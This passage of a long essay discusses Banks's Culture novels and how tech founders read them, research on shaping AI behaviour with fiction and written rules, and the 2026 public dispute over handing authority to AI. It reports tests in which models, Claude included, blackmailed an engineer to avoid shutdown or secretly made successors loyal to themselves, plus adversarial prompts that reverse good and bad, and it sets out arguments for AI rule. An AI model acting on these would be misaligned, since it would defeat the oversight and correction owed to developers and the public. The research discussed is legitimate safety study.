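Paul Graham Raven, a critic who has begun rereading all of Banks's science fiction, uses Jacobs's idea to explain why both left-wing fans and technology magnates admire the Culture. In his November 24, 2026 post *cultural critique commencing*, he proposes that both groups are much closer to the liberal center than they would like to believe. He bases this on the text and sets aside Banks's own opinions. An earlier post on his blog, Velcro City Tourist Board, made the more usual complaint about the "irony-free misparsing of science fiction" by Bezos and other technology entrepreneurs.

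Raven may be right, but a simpler explanation, which doesn't require either group to be secretly liberal, is that they like different things about the Culture. A socialist can put up with the Minds because the society has no owners, while a founder can admire the Minds without thinking much about ownership. To test Raven's idea, someone could ask left-wing fans whether they would accept well-meaning experts running their lives and interfering in foreign countries. If most said no, they probably admire the Culture for something else. "Liberal" is also an awkward word for a society without private property, which most liberals have wanted to protect.

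### What is left for people to do

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) objects to the Minds even if they never mistreat anyone. Yudkowsky admires Banks, calling him "the one to beat" among writers of science-fiction utopias, and thinks *The Player of Games* achieves greatness. His complaint starts from C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where Aslan, a great talking lion, is really the one who defeats the White Witch, though four children share the victory. He had no obvious need of them.

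He thinks people in the Culture are in the same position as the children. If they want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it and never tells them to work it out for themselves. Their games are difficult, but the results have no lasting consequences. They live for about four hundred years without getting any smarter.

Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth, freedom and long life without any Minds to take over as main characters. He argues that anyone who replies that the Minds can't be removed without losing the rest has admitted that they are a drawback people accept for the Culture's benefits. He would rather have people grow into Minds themselves over time. Otherwise, he says, designers should keep superintelligences off the humans' playing field, or give human-level minds different emotions so that they don't feel overshadowed.

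This use of fiction avoids the fallacy Yudkowsky had described the year before. He asks what readers would want if the Culture existed, and draws no conclusion about whether anything like it will exist.

Yudkowsky's last criticism concerns the Culture's good works, which *Consider Phlebas* (1987) describes as the only justification for its people's easy lives. He objects that a good life should be its own justification. He adds that the Minds could do the good works better and faster, and that people would have nothing left to do once they ran out of victims to rescue.

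Banks addresses this in the essay, where he writes that people hate to feel exploited "but they also hate to feel useless", and he offers several remedies. The Culture can adjust how much people supervise its factories, so that there is enough interesting work for those who want it. Contact's missions let everyone else feel "vicariously useful". He told Roberts that people make art because they enjoy it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know that almost any Mind could do it better.

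The factory work is a poor answer to Yudkowsky, because a job that exists to please the worker is the sort of "cute little role" he complains about. Banks partly conceded the point about Contact too. He said the Culture at its worst is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of bread to the villagers, though he thought that was still better than nothing.

His remark about art is stronger, and Amodei makes much the same argument. Amodei writes that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that this doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys getting faster at biking up a mountain even though someone else is far better at it, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from other people.

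This answers the worry about being second best, but Yudkowsky's deeper worry is whether anything people do makes a difference. A mediocre nurse in a busy hospital saves patients who would have died without her. In the Culture, a Mind would have saved them anyway. She could still enjoy the work and be kind to the patients, and many people might be content with that, but she would know that nothing important depended on her.

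Gurgeh's story doesn't clearly support either side. He plays a game, the empire organized around it collapses, and few people in history have had so large an effect. Special Circumstances presumably needed a person to do it, since the empire could have dismissed a victory by a machine. But the Minds chose the purpose, and Gurgeh doesn't know what he is doing until it is over, so he isn't making a destiny for himself as Yudkowsky wants people to do.

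A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that people need the Minds because otherwise someone who craves power will eventually seize it and wreck everything. This is probably the best defense of the Minds, but it works only if they can be trusted. It also sounds much like the president's reason for building Colossus.

*The Culture novels as a dystopia*, a 2025 forum post, is harsher, arguing that the Minds' control is absolute and that Special Circumstances is a sham because the Minds could build agents far more effective than the people they use. Why the Minds use people at all is a good question to ask about many of the plots. But the post is wrong that every novel takes place outside the Culture. Much of *Look to Windward* is set on an Orbital, where a famous composer is about to present a new work. Everyone can have a perfect simulation of the concert, but so many want to attend in person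 that they trade favors for tickets, such as inviting people they can't stand to dinner or agreeing to go camping with them.

### Abundance as a forecast

The scramble for tickets shows that Banks did not think machines could make everything plentiful. Ferguson objects that Musk expects them to come close to doing so. Ferguson considers limitless abundance very unlikely. He writes that Musk explicitly acknowledged in the July 2026 interview with The Economist that his ideas about AI's impact came directly from Banks.

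This criticism applies to Musk's forecast, and it would hold even if he had understood the novels perfectly. It is less fair to Banks, whom Ferguson's headline calls a "prophet" who was wrong. Banks opens his essay by reminding readers that the Culture doesn't exist, though he does go on to make some real predictions. He thought that AI was probably inevitable if humanity survived, and that AIs might well agree to help their makers, but he also thought it entirely possible that they would refuse to have anything to do with humans.

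Banks's account of abundance, however, depends on Orbitals as well as AI, so a founder who promises the Culture's abundance from AI alone leaves out the source of its land. Banks calculated that the matter in one planet like Earth could make 1,500 Orbitals, each with twenty times Earth's surface area and eventually room for about 50 billion people. Together they would have 30,000 times Earth's surface area and room for 75 trillion people, more than twice the Culture's population of 30 trillion. He also acknowledged that the strength of atomic bonds might make such structures impossible.

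Banks would have disagreed with Bezos, who presented humanity's distance from the Culture as a matter of technology. Banks told Roberts that even hunter-gatherers could have a "practical utopia", by which he meant a society that does its best for everyone with whatever it has. He thought people almost never seriously tried to create one, and would probably have to change their own genes to succeed.

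### Which charges hold

The founders have rarely got the plot wrong, mainly because they say so little about it. Amodei says more than the others. His claim that Gurgeh defeats the emperor is fair, because the emperor reaches for a weapon only when he is about to lose. Boucher and McAvan make a worse mistake about the same scene.

The charge that the founders have mistaken a dystopia for a utopia is wrong, because Banks was on the Culture's side and said so. Some of his characters do argue against it. The hero of *Consider Phlebas*, for example, fights for the Culture's enemies because he thinks its people are "ruled by [their] machines". Readers may still find the Culture horrible, but they are then disagreeing with Banks as much as with Musk.

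Critics of the founders are most often right when they say the founders left out something important. When Musk recommended the novels to Rishi Sunak as a picture of life without jobs, he did not say that people in the Culture can live without jobs because nobody owns the factories, which would matter a great deal to a listener about to lose a salary. Amodei left out the Minds, but at least one reader has read them into his essay. *Machina Deus*, a post on the blog Continuations, finds in the essay "a deep longing for a submission to gods", partly because it ends with the Culture. Amodei's praise of autonomy and democracy suggests otherwise, but a sentence about who governs the Culture, and whether he wanted that, would have prevented the confusion.

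In their best-known remarks, the founders don't mention that nobody owns a Mind in the Culture. Minds are citizens, and other AIs design them. Banks told Roberts that to become like the Culture, people would have to develop AIs "and let them be themselves", which he called "another big ask". That would be especially hard for a company that sells access to its AI and trains it to behave as customers expect.

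If Ferguson describes the interview correctly, Musk treated a story as evidence. Amodei mostly did not, since he argues separately for the values he sees in the novel. Anyone who hopes for machines as kind as the Minds has the same problem as Musk. Banks said only that the Culture designs its AIs to want to live, to learn and to enjoy their own thoughts, and a machine could want all this without caring about people.

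## 2024 to 2026: laboratories use robot laws and stories to shape AI behaviour

Since 2024, some laboratories have used fiction to get trained models to behave well. Google DeepMind put a version of Asimov's laws into the instructions of working robots, and Anthropic trained versions of its Claude models on stories about AIs that behave well. Researchers can train two copies of a model on different text and compare them, so they can measure the effect of stories on machines more directly than anyone has measured it on people.

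### Asimov's laws in an office robot

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Google DeepMind used over seven months to collect training data with robots in four office buildings. Each person supervised three to five robots at a time, so the system had to generate most of the tasks itself.

To keep those tasks safe, the team wrote a robot constitution, a list of rules in plain English that a language model receives with each request. Three of the rules are Asimov's, with two changes. The first rule forbids injuring a human but leaves out the clause about inaction, and self-protection ranks above obedience. Ahn and colleagues explain that their robots can't do much, and people's requests were more likely to endanger the robots than the reverse.

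The missing clause leads Asimov's Machines to take over the economy. Without it, as Susan Calvin warns in "Little Lost Robot", a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man and let it hit him. An office robot is unlikely to do that, because other rules in its constitution forbid it to lift anything heavier than a book or to attempt tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical equipment. Under the new ranking, a stranger also can't order the robot to take itself apart, as the bullies order Andrew to do in "The Bicentennial Man".

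A task goes through four steps:

1. A model that turns images into text describes what the robot's camera sees.
2. A language model reads that description along with the constitution and proposes tasks.
3. A second request gives a language model the constitution again and asks it, for each task, either to choose a way of carrying it out or to refuse and give a reason.
4. The system picks one of the accepted tasks at random, and the robot attempts it.

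In one test, the proposed task was to cut a piece of paper with someone's scissors that were on a table. Without the constitution, the checking model passed the task to a person operating the robot remotely. With it, the model refused and cited the rule against sharp objects.

In ordinary use, the check helped only modestly. The team judged 31 of 259 proposed tasks unsuitable. The check rejected 17 of these, along with 28 suitable tasks, and human operators rejected the other 14 unsuitable ones. The rules made more difference in scenes that the team had filled with lifelike toy animals, sharp items and people. In those scenes, giving the model the constitution raised the number of safe and feasible proposals from 9 of 50 to 35 of 50.

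Written rules can clearly change what a model proposes, but the experiment is poor evidence for Asimov's rules in particular. The researchers added or removed the whole constitution at once, and the rule that excluded the scissors was not one of Asimov's. The robots also had protections that don't depend on language. They stopped moving if the force on a joint got too high, they had emergency stop buttons, and a person kept them in sight unless barriers closed off their workspace. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow the rules in its prompt.

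### Rules that a model writes

A year later, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), another Google DeepMind team, argued in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that a few general rules written by hand would miss too many everyday situations. They had models write the rules instead, and named their test the ASIMOV benchmark. In their introduction, they retell "Runaround" better than many popular accounts do, because they recognize that the First Law ends the deadlock.

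Part of the benchmark began with ordinary pictures from robots' cameras. A model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator drew it in. The model then proposed good and bad instructions for the new scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." The benchmark also includes questions based on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, and a set of ethical dilemmas.

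A model improves a rule by generating a case where the rule fails, amending the rule to cover that case, and repeating the process several times. For example, Asimov's First Law would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient, so the amended version requires the robot to minimize harm.

Ordinary words in the generated rules also caused problems. In a live demonstration, a model applying one of these constitutions over a video call correctly rejected using a knife on someone's hand. It also rejected cutting a banana, which it classed as fragile, and an egg, which it classed as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the banana as a failure of common sense and the egg as a moral question on which people disagree.

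### Scoring models on science fiction

Three members of that team also built a test from fiction, *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025). It draws on 824 works, mostly films, television series and novels, but also 95 science books. The three researchers asked a model to recall moments when a robot or AI made a decision, describe the situation and the choice, and invent better and worse alternatives. They did not give it the scripts or novels. This process produced 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules for avoiding the bad decisions.

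The scored part is much smaller, with 51 questions from six works, including "Runaround", *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. Three people marked the answers as acceptable or not, and the main results use the 189 answers they all agreed on. A model's score is how often its judgment matched theirs, so guessing would give about 50 percent.

Both papers also include an "adversary" version of the test, in which the prompt tells the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. The scores below are all for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

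| Rules in the prompt | ASIMOV, normal | ASIMOV, adversary | SciFi, normal | SciFi, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 83.0% | 56.5% | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 128 rules generated from science fiction, amended ten times | 85.8% | 81.4% | 91.5% | 92.3% |

In the normal version, Asimov's three laws do about as well as the 128 generated rules, with a difference of one answer out of 189 on the science fiction questions. These scores are consistent with Yudkowsky's 2001 argument that a machine with a human understanding of words wouldn't need a watertight definition of harm.

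The generated rules do much better when the prompt reverses good and bad. The authors think this is because a rule against harm depends on what the model counts as harmful, whereas a rule against leaving a fenced area hardly depends on the model's values. However, the 128 amended rules run to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, compared with 370 for Asimov's laws. A robot's model would have to process all of that text every time.

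Amendments can also make a constitution worse. One round of amendments raised the Three Laws' score on the normal science fiction questions to 95.8 percent but lowered their other three scores. The summary of *SciFi-Benchmark* lists that 95.8 percent beside the 92.3 percent from the adversary test as if one constitution had achieved both, but none in the paper's main table did.

Some of the gain over having no rules may come from the wording of the question. Sermanet and colleagues asked the model whether an answer violated the constitution when it had one, and whether the answer was desirable when it did not, which they concede is a vaguer question. On the hospital questions in the ASIMOV benchmark, the Three Laws slightly lowered Gemini's score, from 89.7 to 87.6 percent, and slightly raised an OpenAI model's.

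The machines' decisions in the original works matched the human answers only 21.2 percent of the time. The authors present this as a hopeful contrast with real models, but the low figure mostly reflects good-story bias, because a machine that does what it is asked creates little conflict for a plot. The authors acknowledge that stories have this bias.

The researchers also admit that the model got some of the stories wrong. In its question about Skynet, the computer plans a nuclear strike to protect life on the planet, but in the film Skynet is protecting itself. The change makes Skynet sound much more like Colossus. They argue that a moral test doesn't need to match the script, which is reasonable, but it means the test is not a reliable guide to the plot.

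Their boldest suggestion is that any AI capable of turning everything, including people, into paperclips would have the common sense not to. They base this on Gemini's rejection of that plan in a thought experiment about an AI told to make paperclips. But choosing the acceptable answer shows only that a model knows what people want, and that knowledge guarantees little. In their own adversary test, one added paragraph cut the same model's score from 79.4 percent to 23.3 percent without changing what it knew.

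Both papers offer their constitutions for research only, so neither is evidence of what rules Google puts into the robots it releases.

### Learning from stories about rebellious AI

Fiction can influence a model during training, well before anyone gives it a constitution in a prompt, because developers train language models to predict enormous amounts of human writing, including novels and film plots. In January 2026, Amodei worried in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the many stories about AIs rebelling against humanity could shape a model's expectations about its own behavior and cause it to rebel.

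A model trained on hundreds of plots like Skynet's may learn that an AI attacks when someone tries to switch it off, and it may continue the pattern when it is given the role of the AI. This problem differs from that of fictional evidence because the stories could help bring about what they describe even if they are worthless as forecasts.

Amodei offers this as one of several possibilities. Another is an AI that decides it is in a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. He rejects the view that disaster is inevitable. He cites no experiment on the effect of fiction.

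In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a language model on discussion of AI in general. They trained four versions of a fairly small model, changing only what the training text contained about AI. One version got ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, including passages about villains like HAL 9000. The last two got the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of artificial documents. One model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

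They then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which would help an AI gain power, deceive people or avoid shutdown. Some of the situations came from *AI 2027*. In one, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent, and adding the good examples lowered it to 9 percent. Adding the bad examples raised it to 51 percent. Because the artificial documents covered the same situations as these questions, the researchers also held back a second set of questions that had no matching documents. On that set, the good examples still cut the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent, but the bad examples made no difference.

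The benefit of the good examples lasted through the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model given good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model given ordinary text. The model given extra bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away. If so, a laboratory that deleted every story about an evil AI might make that later training less effective.

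These results support Amodei's worry about writing on AI in general more than a worry about fiction in particular. The added documents included news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction passages and film plots, and the filter removed factual discussion along with the stories. The evidence is also limited. The models were far weaker than the leading ones, each version was trained only once because of the cost, and the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

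### Which characters a model copies

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the effect of stories alone, using stories about people. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 short scenes in which one person helps another. In 100 of them, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. Afterward, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless scenes gave harmful advice in about 1 percent of conversations with insults.

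Models also picked up traits that no character states. In another set of scenes, a helper gives good advice about spreadsheets while the narration hints, through her body language, that she dislikes them. After training on these scenes, a Chinese model called Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over comforting someone 16 percent of the time. After training on scenes that hinted she enjoyed spreadsheets, the model chose the spreadsheet task 66 percent of the time.

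The researchers gave polite, helpful characters one odd habit and dismissive characters another. For example, when told not to do something, one group would talk about bees and the other about crows. The model adopted the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 percent of the time, so characters who resemble an AI assistant seem to influence it most.

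If that holds for stories about machines, a soft-spoken ship's computer that turns on its crew would be a worse influence than a Terminator, because an assistant has much more in common with the computer. *Story Imprinting* doesn't test this. Its scenes have no AIs and hardly any plot, and they were concentrated late in the model's training, whereas novels are a small part of its original training text.

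### Anthropic's stories about good AIs

Anthropic had a practical reason to try shaping AI behaviour with stories. In 2025 its researchers tested AI models in invented office dilemmas, and some, including Claude, blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that Claude's safety training had focused too narrowly on ordinary conversations. In their view, when the model faced something unfamiliar, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think it most likely learned this from science fiction.

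Their evidence for this is suggestive. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. This is consistent with the model dropping the character Anthropic had trained and playing a different one, but it doesn't show where the model had learned that other character.

The researchers had a model write stories in which AIs behave well, and trained experimental versions of Claude on them. The stories weren't about blackmail. About 12,000 of them showed what the researchers call good mental health, narrating how a character sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Many were about ordinary exchanges with users.

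A mixture of these kinds of stories and documents about how Claude should behave cut the rate of blackmail from 65 percent to 19 percent. That figure doesn't separate the effect of the stories from that of the documents. In a closer comparison, adding the 12,000 stories to the material the researchers already had reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. The researchers don't know which feature of the stories helped, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have done as well.

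Other kinds of training data also worked, and one was more efficient than stories. The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very like those in the tests, which only reduced average misbehavior on three tests from 22 percent to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. It fell to about 1 percent with a small set of conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and Claude gives advice. The largest set of temptation examples, about 28 times the size, did equally well on the three tests but worse on a broader audit of the model's behavior.

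Stories and advice may therefore both help because they have room to explain why an action is right. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the benefit of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. But they tested a limited set of situations and can't rule out that Claude would do harm in others.

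A model that scores well on one test can still misbehave in other situations. When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial temptations like those in the tests, the model's rate of blackmail fell nearly to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often in situations far from that training than Claude Opus 4.5, the first released model to get the newer kinds of training. Models trained on documents about Claude's principles also answered questions about Claude's beliefs differently from questions about their own, which suggests that they hadn't fully taken on the character. A laboratory would be unwise to assume that a model trained on good stories will behave well in situations unlike any the laboratory has tested.

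### Good conduct and good rulers

Anthropic took its standard of good behavior from a document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), and used stories to teach that standard. The constitution asks Claude to be very useful to the people it works with, but also honest, considerate and concerned for the wider world. Amodei says it explains principles at length instead of listing prohibitions, as an older approach would have, and encourages Claude to think of itself as a particular kind of person. He compares the process to a child imitating the virtues of fictional role models. Yudkowsky wanted designers to build an AI with a kind will, and this approach is closer to that than to Asimov's ranked commands.

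The role models in this case are AIs that accept human control, not rulers. After training on the advice conversations, one version of Claude faced the blackmail scenario again and considered five options, including using an engineer's affair against him. It decided to let the company decommission it, reasoning that the new managers had the right to set different priorities. Colossus would have launched a missile, and a Mind would never be in that position because nobody in the Culture owns one. Tice and colleagues likewise counted it as good behavior when a model built its successor to the developers' specification.

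These experiments are evidence that stories can change what a model does, but they hardly bear on whether a machine like the Minds should govern. If a laboratory trained a model on thousands of new stories about the Culture and the model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 percent to 5, the stories would have worked. But the test doesn't put the model in charge of anybody, so it couldn't show whether people living under the model would be able to correct its mistakes or remove it. Tice and colleagues point out that people could use methods like theirs to instill good or bad values, and they leave the choice of values to others.

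The Culture novels would also be risky training text if models copy likable, helpful characters as readily as *Story Imprinting* suggests. In *The Player of Games*, the drone that looks after Gurgeh on his journey and saves his life is the same machine that blackmailed him into going.

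## 2026: the dispute over handing authority to AI

The laboratories' experiments with stories and written rules produced machines meant to accept human control. In the autumn of 2026, a public argument began over whether the most capable machines should eventually stop accepting it. A "handover" is the deliberate transfer of lasting authority over society to AI, and critics call support for it "handoverism".

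Handing authority to AI would mean government by machines, the part of the Culture that founders leave out when they recommend it. Yet few people in the dispute mention the Culture, Asimov's robots or Colossus. They talk more about gods, pets and self-driving cars.

### Alexander's five forms

Scott Alexander, the blogger who had rewritten *AI 2027*, defended handing authority to AI in his essay "Against Against Handover", which set out five forms of handover. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a post in an investor's newsletter, placed them on a slider that starts at "Today: humans" and moves through Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

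Several of the names come from politics. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic and imposed secular reforms from above, and the army later removed elected governments that it thought were abandoning them. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state is about the smallest government anyone proposes, and does little except protect people from force and fraud. A reader who took the slider to measure how much the machine controls would therefore expect the night-watchman state near the start rather than next to God.

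Critics mostly quote the fifth form, in which people build a godlike AI and "determine to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. Alexander would then prefer to let the AI choose its own direction and humanity's, and he suggests the prompt "please arrange the world as you see fit". The prompt resembles an order to a genie, but no later order would matter.

The argument is stronger than it sounds because it is conditional. Suppose a woman knows that a machine is wiser than she is and wants exactly what she would want if she had thought everything through. Any order she gives it will either match its plan and change nothing, or differ from the plan and lead to a result she would regret. Such a machine might leave parliaments in place if people cared enough about governing themselves. Someone who accepts the condition and still objects has to say that people should make their own decisions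 even when they know those decisions will be worse.

Most of the dispute is about the condition. Alexander's phrase leaves open who "we" are and what ought to satisfy them.

### Teslo's objections

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) brought the idea to a wider audience on November 11. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, begins with a man who builds AI at one of the big laboratories. He told her that permanent rule by a benevolent AI was not his preference, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived, and that it was much better than everyone dying.

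In its broadcast, Colossus offers the world nearly the same choice, between peace under its rule and the peace of the dead. The engineer's version involves no threat from a machine, but he also has to justify ruling out every other possibility. He gave a reason in passing when he said that people can no longer stop superintelligence from arriving. If they still can, his comparison leaves out other possible outcomes.

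Teslo distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. People who support a handover want humanity to survive, in comfort, under a machine's direction. Teslo's main example of successionism is an essay in which Ginevra Lily Davis calls humans a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system. Musk has used the same image, describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader".

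She has three complaints about that future. She can't see what democracy would mean in it, or when most of humanity would consent to it. She finds no satisfying account of how people would remain useful to each other. She also doubts that anyone could establish the machine's benevolence. She writes that concrete descriptions of a handover are rare, and that the most detailed is *AI 2040*, a proposal by some of the most prominent people in AI safety.

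Teslo also told The New York Times that AI is the first technology whose stated goal is to reduce human agency. This slightly overstates the case for AI in general, since most AI companies advertise the opposite, but it better describes handing authority to AI. Older machines also made many decisions for people, but people still set the goals, such as the temperature a thermostat maintains.

Her evidence for how common the view is comes largely from conversations. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites her estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with a higher share inside the companies. A figure like that needs a careful survey, because a listener could easily count someone like the engineer in her opening as a supporter. He expects machine rule and would settle for it, but he doesn't want it.

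### Ball and the "silent consensus"

On November 16 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to many more people in a post on X. Two days later OpenAI published Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture Dean Ball gave at Harvard in October. Ball is OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI. The essay carries a note that the views are his own.

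According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said in the lecture that people in the industry largely expect AI to become better than humans at running companies and governments, and therefore to take control of them. He said he despises this "silent consensus," which in his view is agreement that the outcome is inevitable, not necessarily that it is good.

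His evidence against inevitability is the labor market. He argued that a believer in the consensus, if told five or ten years ago what today's AI would be like, would have predicted far more unemployment, and far more human disempowerment generally, than there is. This is a fair criticism of the believers' forecasts, but it is weaker as reassurance about who will be in charge, because people can have jobs and still lose control. In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the Machines have abolished unemployment and also govern the world.

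Ball admitted he could be wrong. He said people may have to give up many of liberalism's basic principles if companies run entirely by AI start to beat companies run by people. He also said the industry lacks "a positive vision for our institutional future". He hoped people would use AI to expand their own abilities, but that leaves open how a government should keep control of it.

### The Axios report

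The argument became a dispute between companies on November 25, when Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees. According to her unnamed sources, these employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it can do so safely.

Mills gives the best version of the case for handing authority to AI. Supporters argue that if an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it take over is irrational and perhaps unethical, because people will die who didn't have to. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

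The comparison is persuasive for driving because nearly everyone agrees on the measure. A city can count injuries per million miles and take the cars off the road if the number rises. Government has no such measure. A machine that raised pensions by cutting spending on schools would please some people and anger others, and no statistic could show which group was right. A machine with lasting authority would also be much harder to remove than the cars.

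Mills's most quotable evidence was an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". In AI safety, a boxed system is one confined so that it can't act on the world directly. A god in a box could only answer questions, but it could still rule, even if the people asking them seemed to be in charge. Asimov's Machines, for example, govern by giving advice.

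But the slide is poor evidence of what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, traces the slide in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) to a 2023 presentation about the company's safety policy, and doubts that it went through full corporate approval. He says he found nothing that came closer to supporting the charge.

Mills also collected four of Amodei's own remarks:

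- He said in February 2026 that "in life-critical, safety-critical cases" people will want to turn decisions over to AI, though society will need time to adapt.
- He said in the same month that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- He predicted in 2024 that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists.
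- He suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI systems might one day distribute resources.

Only the last resembles governing, and Amodei offered it as speculation. The remark about research was a forecast, but Mills summarizes it as a claim that AI "should" oversee research. She does include his view that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. She also quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

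People under a machine government would lose their power over the rules, so "free will" is also the wrong name for what is at stake. They could still make choices, just as a prisoner has free will but can't decide how the prison operates.

### What the executives said

Anthropic's rivals had been criticizing the idea of handing authority to AI for weeks without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future and thought it was important to argue for it. At a New York Times conference in November, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). In September he had told the United Nations Security Council that autonomous systems could make decisions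 that people no longer understand.

The best argument for speaking out this way is that believing AI rule is inevitable can help bring it about. If every engineer assumes that machines will rule, nobody designs the institutions that would prevent it. But Altman and Wang did not say which decisions should stay with people, or how people would take back a decision they had handed to AI.

Amodei answered Axios the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to the old argument for autocracy. A dictator may decide faster than a parliament, but people are still right to refuse one. This objection holds even if the machine would decide better, so it answers both the argument from self-driving cars and Alexander's "God".

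He then distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do a task. Letting AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write a whole piece of software is often desirable, he wrote, and will save many lives. He also wrote that companies should slow down or stop in some cases, such as when automation threatens severe job losses or when AI helps build the next generation of AI without enough human supervision.

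The distinction is sound, but some tasks fall on both sides of it. Designing a cancer drug is a task. Choosing which of ten thousand patients will get the only thousand doses is also a task, but it gives whoever does it power over people's lives. The same is true of the 2024 suggestion about distributing resources, and Asimov's Machines came to govern by planning production.

*Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reported that Amodei responded by accusing rival executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying that they repeat slogans about human control without building anything different. Amodei and his rivals all had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their opening-day price during the argument. Ball, who works for one of the rivals, had conceded much of Amodei's point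 in October when he said that the industry had no positive vision for its institutions. But Amodei's phrase "legitimate democratic processes" doesn't describe a design either, and his critics could fairly ask which processes he means.

Axios stood by its report. Williams, writing on December 5, did not believe the denial. He argued that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Statements by colleagues are good evidence about the company, and might matter more than its chief executive's opinion if those colleagues design the systems, but they are weaker evidence that he was insincere. Mowshowitz, who does not defend the laboratories' plans, found the reply consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements.

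### Whether anyone has another plan

Mowshowitz thinks the argument over who secretly favors a handover misses a bigger problem. On December 4 he wrote that every alternative to a handover he has seen, apart from not building superintelligence, is either worse or too unstable to last. He says most AI leaders know the public doesn't want a handover but have nothing better, so they talk about "doing something democratic" and hope someone will work out the details.

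The instability comes from competition. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to recommend routes, and a manager at each approves every change. One company drops the approval step and delivers a day sooner. The other must do the same or lose customers. After enough steps like this, the managers decide very little, even if nobody at either company believes that machines should rule. Mowshowitz quotes a more general version of this point from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon, who said that "it is easy to be against handoff in principle" but that organizations that give more of themselves to AI have tended to succeed.

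This is probably the best argument that a handover will happen, but it doesn't show that one should. It is also incomplete, because governments often forbid things that would give a company an advantage, and a law requiring a manager's approval would bind both shipping companies equally. The argument is harder to answer between countries, which have no common government to enforce such a law.

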